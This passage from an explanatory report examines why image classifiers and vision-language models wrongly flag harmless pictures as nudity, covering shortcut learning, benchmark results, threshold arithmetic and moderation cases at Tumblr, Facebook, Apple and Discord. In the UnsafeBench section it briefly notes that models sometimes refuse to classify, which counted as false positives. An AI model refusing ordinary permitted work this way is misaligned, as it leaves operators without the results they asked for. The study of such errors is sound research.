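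Later work questions how much of the CounterAnimal drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal from its surroundings, and the drop was still about 10 and 6 points for two versions of CLIP. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar species. This is plausible, because a vulture usually has its wings spread in the sky but not in a tree. CounterAnimal shows that CLIP does worse on some natural groups of photographs, but separating the causes requires edited pictures like those of Xiao and colleagues.

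### Faults that pass to other classifiers

A small classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings can inherit CLIP's shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied this problem by training a classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Their data combined 2,597 older chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH with 535 X-rays from a GitHub collection that included COVID-19 cases.

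The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, with both classes weighted equally. It classified every NIH image correctly, but on the GitHub images its accuracy was 75.2% and its false positive rate was 40%. To find out why, the researchers used BiLRP, a method that shows which parts of two images make their embeddings similar. For pairs of COVID-19 patients, the similarity came largely from text printed on the X-rays.

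The small classifier may be partly responsible. All the NIH images were negative, so it could learn to label any image from GitHub as positive, as the earlier COVID-19 networks did. The BiLRP result is better evidence of a fault in PubMedCLIP itself, because it did not depend on the small classifier.

Kauffmann and colleagues found similar faults in general-purpose networks. CLIP rated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner, and pasting a logo onto every test picture lowered its accuracy at identifying types of truck from 85.0% to 80.5%. In pictures of fish, the networks responded mainly to the people holding them, with CLIP responding most to faces. Leu and colleagues' heatmaps for a nudity classifier built on CLIP also centred on faces, so the classifier may have inherited this shortcut from CLIP, although neither study tested this.

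### Traces of the camera

Embeddings can contain patterns that people cannot see in the picture. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) examined 47 pretrained networks to see whether their embeddings reveal how a picture was taken or saved. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the amount of JPEG compression from the embedding. With networks trained on captions, it could exceed 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six levels. A classifier could also predict the camera's manufacturer better than chance with 95% of each picture covered.

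These traces affected predictions mainly when they coincided with the labels. The researchers classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours in the embedding. Accuracy rose when they gave pictures in the correct category the same compression as the test picture and all others a different one, and fell when they reversed this. Accuracy changed the most for networks trained on captions. Assigning the compression at random made little difference.

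In another test, the networks were given a photograph and had to find a second one of the same object, taken with a different type of camera. Some networks that were nearly perfect fell below 85% when the wrong choices came from the same type of camera as the given photograph.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated where the traces come from. Among 40 million LAION pictures with camera records, they found that camera settings were linked to subject. Football pictures, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of building plots. The researchers then trained networks on three samples of 6.4 million pictures in which the strength of this link, measured by Cramér's V (0 for no link, 1 for a perfect one), was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. In networks trained on the sample with the strongest link, camera differences interfered most with recognising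 the subject.

They tested the cause more directly by recompressing ImageNet and varying how often the JPEG settings matched an image's category. The more often they matched, the more the network relied on compression. As expected of a shortcut, frequent matches made the network do worse on ordinary test pictures but better on test pictures recompressed in the same way.

When a nudity classifier's nude and safe pictures come from different sources, the embedding could therefore separate the two sets even if they looked alike to a person.

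Stojnić and colleagues also greatly reduced the sensitivity to both compression and cameras with a fairly simple fix. During training, they randomly changed the colours of pictures, blurred them and turned some grey. The network's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test made of drawings, rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Training against JPEG traces alone also reduced the sensitivity to other traces, unlike the fixes in the Whac-A-Mole experiments, which made networks rely more on other shortcuts. Randomly changing colours might also weaken a skin-colour shortcut, but the researchers did not test this.

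### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model connects an image network, often one trained like CLIP, to a language model that answers questions about the picture. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models report objects because of their usual surroundings. For each object, the researchers asked GPT-4 for things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each cue. The researchers asked the model whether the object was in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs, using three versions of a yes-or-no question.

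The table shows results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A false report means the model answered "yes" when the object was absent.

| Model | Recognised, with cue | Recognised, without cue | False reports, with cue | False reports, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
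| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The misleading cues made false reports about 5 to 23 times as common. LLaVA, for example, tended to report a bird when the image showed only a feeder. These figures describe unfavourable cases, because the researchers kept the cue with the largest effect for each object. The effects were larger than those from random rankings, but the researchers caution against using the numbers to compare models. Photographs without the cue may also differ in other ways, such as showing the object smaller.

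Asking models to describe a scene first gave only partial protection against shortcuts. On ImageNet pictures, it reduced false reports when a misleading cue was present, from 9.5% to 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and from 12.5% to 5.6% for LLaVA. But both models also missed more real objects. On pictures without the cue, Qwen2-VL's recognition fell from 91.9% to 82.3% and LLaVA's from 85.2% to 72.0%. Telling the models to ignore misleading backgrounds actually raised LLaVA's false reports, to 24.6%.

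The image network causes part of the problem. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its embeddings, without any language model, and recognition still dropped by about 6 points when the cue was missing. A prompt cannot easily correct this, because the language model receives the picture only through that network.

### Moderation by written policy

An operator can use a vision-language model for moderation by writing down what counts as unacceptable and sending that text with each picture. The operator can then exempt medical photographs or paintings by changing a sentence, whereas a conventional classifier would need new labels and more training.

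*UnsafeBench* compared three such models with five conventional classifiers on about 10,000 pictures, some from the web and some made by image generators. Each of the three models received three prompts. The first asked whether the picture was safe, the second added a definition of the forbidden content, and the third also told the model to disregard its own definition of "unsafe". A small language model sorted the answers into "safe", "unsafe" and "uncertain", and the majority label became the model's result. Refusals to answer counted as "unsafe", so an overcautious model could produce false positives by refusing.

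The benchmark scores each classifier by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where recall is the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier finds. For sexual content, the scores were:

| Classifier | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | vision-language model | 0.847 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | conventional | 0.785 |
| LLaVA | vision-language model | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP | vision-language model | 0.777 |
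| MultiHeaded | conventional | 0.757 |
| NSFW_Detector | conventional | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | conventional | 0.624 |

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, clearly did best, but the other two models did about as well as Stable Diffusion's much simpler filter. F1 scores don't show how often a classifier flags harmless pictures. GPT-4V's score could come from a precision and recall of 85% each, or from a precision of 75% and a recall of 97%.

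*UnsafeBench* discusses false positive rates only for hateful images. GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe pictures in that category, while Q16, a conventional classifier, flagged 16.6%. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images, and Q16 missed 30.6%. The researchers found the pictures by searching for unsafe keywords, so many of the safe ones probably resembled hateful ones, and the false positive rate on ordinary uploads should be lower. The figures also can't be applied to nudity, which is usually easier to define than hate. But they show that the model with the best overall score can flag far more harmless pictures than a simpler one.

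GPT-4V's performance also varied with the wording of the policy. Its overall F1 was 0.61 with the first prompt, and 0.68 and 0.71 with the two prompts that included definitions.

Classifying 1,000 pictures with GPT-4V cost about $20 and took 50 minutes, or two cents and three seconds per picture. At that rate, a platform with a million uploads a day would pay $20,000 daily and need about 35 requests running at once. Using several prompts per picture would cost more. These figures date from 2024, and prices and speeds have probably changed since.

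A platform could save money by sending the model only the pictures that a cheap classifier has flagged. The model could then clear a dune that the classifier mistook for nudity, but it would never receive the nudes that the classifier missed. The model would also be less useful as a check if both systems used the same image network, since they could make the same mistakes.

The results for GPT-4V don't show how the models of 2026 would perform. The newest model Hosseini and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5, came out in February 2026, but they tested it on everyday objects, not on a nudity policy. *UnsafeBench* has no separate results for deserts, food or other harmless pictures with skin-like colours. So none of these studies tests whether a current vision-language model would flag a dune as nudity.

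The set of 400 desert images proposed earlier would work for this, with a few changes. The tester should ask for a description as well as a verdict, because a model might correctly describe an empty desert and still call it unsafe. Repeating the test with several wordings of the policy, and counting refusals separately, would show whether the errors come from the image or the instructions.

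## How thresholds, rare targets and weak review turn errors into wrongful removals

On the seized phone with few nude pictures, most of the colour rule's flags were wrong. A much more accurate classifier can have the same problem on a large platform, where nudity may be rarer still. Suppose a platform receives 10 million images a day, and 1 in 1,000 is nude. The classifier catches 95% of the nude images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 9,500 of the 10,000 nude images and 9,990 of the 9,990,000 harmless ones, so just over half of its flags are wrong.

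Precision depends on three numbers:

precision = (r × b) / [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, r is the share of nudes the classifier catches, and f is the false positive rate. If only 1 in 10,000 images is nude, the same classifier flags 950 nudes and 9,999 harmless images, so about 9% of its flags are correct. To reach 90% precision at that base rate, it could flag only about one in 95,000 harmless images. To be reasonably sure that it met that rate, a tester would need to run about 285,000 harmless images through it without a single flag. Leu and colleagues' control set had 11,685 images.

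### Where to set the threshold

When a platform raises the threshold, the amount of additional nudity it misses depends on how well the scores separate nude images from harmless ones. The table's figures rest on the assumption that the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, positioned so that the second row matches the example.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Nudes caught | Nudes missed | Harmless images flagged | Precision | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is nude |
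|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 9,920 | 80 | 99,900 | 9% | 1% |
| As in the example | 0.1% | 9,500 | 500 | 9,990 | 49% | 9% |
| Higher | 0.01% | 8,450 | 1,550 | 999 | 89% | 46% |
| Highest | 0.001% | 6,810 | 3,190 | 100 | 99% | 87% |

Moving from the second row to the third removes about 9,000 false alarms a day but misses 1,050 more nudes. Moving to the fourth row removes only 900 more false alarms and misses 1,640 more nudes.

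Which row is best depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that an image belongs to the forbidden category, flagging it lowers the expected cost when

p > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the platform should flag images that are more likely than not to be forbidden. If it considers missing a forbidden image 100 times as bad as a false flag, it should flag any image with more than about a 1% chance of being forbidden. A platform that fears missing child abuse may therefore choose the first row, where most flags are wrong.

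That choice is defensible if the platform only blurs a flagged picture or sends it to a reviewer. If the platform deletes the picture or closes the account, a false flag does much more harm, and the threshold should be higher. A platform can also use two thresholds, a low one for review and a high one for automatic removal.

Raising the threshold is less effective against errors caused by a shortcut, because a picture with the misleading property can score very high. One of the safe deserts Goh generated from open_nsfw scored 0.9, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would not have cleared it. Shortcuts also concentrate the errors on particular people. Suppose a platform suspends an account after three flags, and someone uploads 100 harmless pictures. With random errors at a rate of 0.1%, the chance of suspension is about 1 in 6,500. If the pictures are of deserts and the classifier flags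 15% of desert pictures, suspension is almost certain, though the classifier's overall false positive rate may still be 0.1%.

### Harmless pictures flagged on five services

Tumblr, a blogging platform, announced on 3 December 2018 that it would ban adult content from 17 December. Apple had removed the Tumblr app from its App Store in November after child pornography was found on the service, according to iClarified's *Tumblr to Ban All Adult Content Starting December 17th* (2018). On the day of the announcement, users were already complaining that inoffensive images had been flagged, The Verge reported in *Tumblr is already flagging innocent posts as porn* (2018). Users told The Independent that some of the flagged posts appeared to be Tumblr's own (*Tumblr ban on pornography ban flags vast number of posts across site*).

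The Techdirt article *Tumblr's New 'No Sex' Rules Show The Problems Of FOSTA* reproduces examples from a long list of flagged posts about design patents, including one on heart-shaped necklaces. Patent drawings are usually black lines on white, so if the filter reacted to them, skin-like colour was not the cause.

Tumblr said that it would rely partly on automated systems, but none of these reports identifies the classifier, its threshold or the reason for the mistakes. The Irish Times' *Tumblr adult content ban* points out that the company had billions of posts to moderate in about two weeks. Tumblr also had a strong reason to choose a low threshold, because it had been removed from the App Store over abuse it had missed. A low threshold would explain why so many kinds of harmless posts were flagged, but this is an inference from the circumstances.

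Tumblr's rules were also hard to automate. According to PhoneArena's *Tumblr announces "adult content" ban that starts in two weeks*, the site still allowed nudity in art and female nipples in posts about breastfeeding or health. Even a classifier that correctly recognised every naked body would therefore have flagged permitted posts.

In Facebook's best-known case, in 2020, it removed a Newfoundland seed business's advertisement showing onions in a wicker basket. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Facebook first objected to "products with overtly sexual positioning" and in a second notice called the picture sexually suggestive. Meg Sinclair, Facebook Canada's head of communications, confirmed that the company used automated technology and said that sometimes "it doesn't know a walla walla onion from a, well, you know". Facebook restored the advertisement and apologised.

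This error is better documented than the London desert case because the company admitted it and the picture is known. The cause is still uncertain. Techdirt plausibly attributes the error to the onions' round shape and flesh tones, but Sinclair did not say which property caused it. Recolouring the onions green and running the picture again would have been an easy first test.

The evidence for Twitter's error with rocket launches is thinner. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 453*, dated 3 January 2023, records that the platform's automated moderation mistook pictures of launches for pornography and suspended accounts. The entry rests on one Business Insider article, which repeats a Quartz report based on a former Twitter employee's account. That person blamed the company's reliance on machine learning tools. The entry contains no statement from Twitter and no explanation of whether the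 rocket's outline, its exhaust or something else triggered the flags.

In 2025 many users complained that Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, had suspended their accounts over child exploitation they had nothing to do with. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* states that Meta acknowledged some errors, denied a widespread issue and reversed bans after journalists intervened. The summary is AI-generated and describes automated systems only as the "likely" cause. It does not establish that images led to the bans, so the case is evidence of wrongful suspensions but provides little evidence about image classifiers.

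Apple's mistake had the mildest consequence. In July 2026, 404 Media's *Apple’s iMessage Scanning Flagged a Video of My Friend's Dog as Nudity* described a video of a dog lying on her back while her owner rubbed her chest. Apple's messaging app blurred the video and warned the recipient that it might be sensitive. The dog's nipples are visible on close inspection, so the system may have mistaken them for a person's. Pale skin or the pose could also explain the warning, and one video isn't enough to tell which did. A low threshold is easier to justify when, as here, the recipient of a wrongly blurred video only has to tap the screen to see it.

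### What failed at Discord

Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts between May and early July 2026. Users complained that they had posted chessboards, game textures and screenshots of Minecraft inventories. Discord described a different kind of system from those in the onion and rocket cases, although the errors look similar at first.

*Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, a post by donn on the forum Tildes, reproduces the company's explanation in full. Discord said that it flags a picture by "matching it against known harmful material" and that this can produce false positives. The system is supposed to pause the user's uploads while staff check the picture, but a bug made it ban the account instead. The same bug kept the ban in place after staff cleared the account.

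So the reviewers' correct decisions had no effect. Discord said the bug had affected about 8,200 accounts from May onwards and another 200 on the most recent weekend, and that it had restored all of them. Other users dispute this in a note under the company's post on X, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*.

Images of grids account for only a small share of Discord's mistaken bans. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, wrote that the weekend's roughly 200 bans involved "grid-like images" and that about 8,000 earlier bans involved other harmless images, as quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. PetaPixel's headline, *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026), instead attributes nearly all of the bans to grids.

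### How picture matching makes mistakes

Matching usually relies on a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of a picture that changes little when someone resizes or compresses it. PetaPixel, following the British regulator Ofcom, explains the usual steps. A program turns the picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into squares, then gives each square a value according to its brightness relative to its neighbours. Together, the values form the hash. The program compares it with the hashes of known abuse images, often by counting the positions at which two hashes differ:

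distance = number of differing bits / total number of bits

If the distance is below a threshold, the program reports a match. With PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used system, each company sets this threshold itself, according to Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* (child sexual abuse material). PhotoDNA only compares pictures and doesn't interpret what they show. It needs no labelled examples of safe and unsafe pictures, so it can't learn a shortcut from them.

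Perceptual hashing can still confuse two pictures. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) reports that, with a method called PDQ, resizing a picture changed 2.4% of its hash on average, while the hashes of different pictures differed by 50% on average. But some resized copies differed from the original by as much as 46%, and some pairs of different pictures differed by as little as 28%, so no threshold could have caught every copy without also matching a few unrelated pictures.

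A larger database also produces more false matches, because the program compares each upload with every hash in it. In 2023 databases around the world held more than 29 million hashes of abuse images, according to Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023). Suppose a harmless picture has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any particular hash. Its chance of matching at least one of the 29 million is then about 29 in a million, which would produce about 290 false matches a day among 10 million daily uploads. Rare targets therefore cause the same problem for hash matching as for a trained classifier.

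Grids might be especially easy to confuse. Shrinking a picture of a chessboard to eight by eight squares leaves little except alternating light and dark, and any picture with the same pattern would get a similar hash. If the database contained one abuse image with that pattern, perhaps a page of thumbnails, many harmless grids could match it. Discord has not confirmed anything like this, and this explanation would not account for the 8,000 bans over other images.

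It is also uncertain whether a perceptual hash was responsible. In its 2023 article, Discord described using PhotoDNA together with a trained model that judges how similar two pictures are. The model was meant to find abuse images that were not yet in any database. "Similarity matching" in the 2026 statement could refer to either system. donn blamed a "neural hash collision" in the title of their post, and PetaPixel cited a Reddit user's comment linking the case to perceptual hashing, but neither had inside knowledge of the fault.

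If the trained model produced the false matches, its embeddings may contain a misleading pattern, as with CLIP and the logos on garbage trucks. Discord could help settle this by publishing which system matched the grids and how close the matches were. The only failure established so far is in the program that carried out the bans.

### Why the same errors return

Most people whose pictures a platform wrongly removes may never challenge the decision. Discord's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers March 2025 to March 2026, before the bug, gives some idea of how often people appeal. In its category for child sexualization, Discord disabled 861,627 accounts and imposed 1,614,744 milder penalties, such as warnings. It received 309,305 appeals, about one for every eight penalties of either kind. The share of people who appealed could be lower, because one person can appeal more than once,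 or higher, because one person can receive several penalties.

Suppose owners appeal the removal of one in eight of the 9,990 harmless images in the opening example, and every appeal succeeds. The platform restores about 1,250 images, and the other 8,740 stay down.

Discord granted 25,774 of those 309,305 appeals, or 8.3%, although its table lists 8.47%. These reversals are about 1% of all interventions in the category, which is closer to a minimum error rate than an estimate. People who did not appeal may have broken the rules, or may have given up or opened a new account. The category also includes written messages, so the figures do not measure the accuracy of an image classifier.

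Even a successful appeal may not improve the system. According to Discord's 2023 account, pictures that staff confirm as abuse go into the PhotoDNA database, and other platforms can then detect them automatically. The account describes no similar process for pictures that staff have cleared.

A platform could make its classifier worse by retraining it on past moderation decisions. If the platform treats every removal without a successful appeal as correct, a wrongly removed desert photo whose owner never appealed becomes another training image labelled "nude". Training on such images can strengthen the classifier's association between sand and nudity.

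Systems that run on the user's device send their developers very little information. Apple's warning feature analyses pictures on the phone, and Apple never learns that the software detected nudity in a FaceTime call, according to MacRumors. Apple collects statistics only from people who agree to it. These include the number of pictures identified as explicit and the percentage of taps on each option in the warning, according to Apple's *Improve Sensitive Content Warning & Privacy* (2025). The statistics are totals, and Apple uses techniques that hide any one person's contribution.

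From such totals, Apple could tell that people often choose to view the picture, but not whether they saw a harmless dog or a nude they wanted to see. Users can send reported pictures to Apple, but Apple describes that channel as being for harmful and illegal nudity. The lack of data does protect privacy, and few people would want a company to collect their private pictures to improve a filter.

Companies that have the data often publish counts from which readers cannot calculate an error rate. Snap, for instance, reports 3,610,182 enforcement actions in the second half of 2025 after automated tools detected a violation. A lower detection threshold would raise this number both by catching more forbidden material and by punishing more innocent people. Discord's report is unusually detailed about appeals but gives no false positive rate for any of its detection tools.

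### What automation saves

Without a classifier, people would have to look at all 10 million pictures. At five seconds each, that would take about 13,900 hours a day, which would require more than 1,700 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking only the 19,490 flagged pictures takes 27 hours, which four people could do in one shift. The classifier therefore saves most of the work even though half of its flags are wrong.

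Real platforms face similar volumes. Discord received 34.3 million reports in its reporting period, excluding spam. Platformer's older article *Inside Discord’s reform movement for banned users* put Discord's trust and safety team at 200 people. If all 200 only read reports, each would have to handle nearly 700 per working day, or one about every 42 seconds. The team may have grown since, and several reports can concern the same incident, but a few more reviewers would not close a gap this large. Thorn, which makes detection software, likewise argues that there is far more abuse material than people could review. Thorn has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

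Missing child abuse also harms people in a way that missing a nude usually doesn't. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child exploitation to the American clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025, or about 28,000 a day. Not every report concerns an image or proves a crime, but Discord notes that a previously unknown picture can indicate that a child is being abused now. If a platform raised its threshold to flag fewer harmless pictures, it would fail to report some of that abuse.

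Automation also reduces how many pictures of abuse people have to see. Looking at them is distressing, and the same picture may reach a platform thousands of times. Discord said in 2023 that its staff review every match that is not an exact PhotoDNA match, which implies that exact copies may not need another look. But with a low threshold for everything else, reviewers have to open more pictures to find the same number of violations.

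### What review, appeals and error rates can correct

Human review before a penalty is the strongest protection against errors like flagging sand dunes, because hardly anyone would mistake a desert or an onion for a naked person. Suppose reviewers wrongly clear 2% of the flagged nudes and wrongly confirm 2% of the flagged harmless pictures. In the opening example, they confirm 9,310 nudes and about 200 harmless pictures, so precision rises from 49% to 98%. If 1 image in 10,000 is a nude, precision rises from 9% to 82%.

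The second figure is probably too optimistic. A reviewer who sees ten harmless pictures for every nude may start clearing them without looking properly, as Forsyth feared with parents and apple pies. Reviewers can also make the same errors as a classifier. A reviewer who finds a woman in sportswear more indecent than a shirtless man will confirm a biased classifier's flags.

Reviewers can't catch the 500 nudes that the classifier passed, because they never see them. Review also can't fix a bad rule. A reviewer who followed Facebook's old policy would have removed the photo of the girl fleeing napalm. As Discord's case showed, a correct review helps only if the rest of the system acts on it. A platform could catch such a bug by checking daily that every account its staff cleared had been reopened.

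Appeals bring in information that a reviewer may lack, such as the purpose of a medical photograph. In the European Union, people can also take some disputes to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it examined 229 removals under rules on adult nudity and sexual activity between April 2025 and March 2026, and disagreed with the platform in 111 cases, or 48%.

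This does not mean that platforms get half of their nudity decisions wrong, because the centre saw only cases that users cared enough to dispute and could only examine content that the platforms handed over. Many of its disagreements with platforms may concern policy. In one, Facebook had removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer who had blurred the nipples as the rules required. The photographer complained in December 2025, and Facebook restored the picture in March 2026.

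The centre also examined 18 complaints about sexual content that a platform had left up, and decided that 11 were justified.

The process mostly fails for suspended accounts. The centre accepted more than 5,000 such disputes, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. In most of the others, it can only issue a non-binding default decision in the user's favour. Few accusations do more damage than sharing child sexual abuse material, but the centre accepts no disputes about it, so people whom Meta wrongly accuses cannot use this route.

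Tumblr also reversed or changed many decisions after internal appeals in Europe. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 3,255 approved appeals, 2,960 rejected ones and 1,441 duplicates, so users won 52% of the time if duplicates are excluded. Discord's users won far less often, but that doesn't show which platform makes more mistakes, because a high success rate can result from removing many harmless posts or from reviewing appeals generously.

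A platform would have to estimate its error rates from random samples. If independent reviewers judged 1,000 randomly chosen flags, it could estimate its precision to within about three percentage points, including cases where nobody appealed. Estimating misses is much harder. If 1 in 10,000 images is a nude, only about 1 in 200,000 passed images is, so a reviewer would expect to examine two million passed images to find ten nudes. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, and correcting for this in the calculation, would reduce the number of images to review but could overlook nudes with very low scores.

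A published average error rate would still not show how often classifiers mistake dunes for nudity. Platforms would therefore need to report separate error rates for the kinds of harmless pictures that classifiers are likely to misjudge, such as deserts, food, animals and clothed women, along with the threshold and the penalty.
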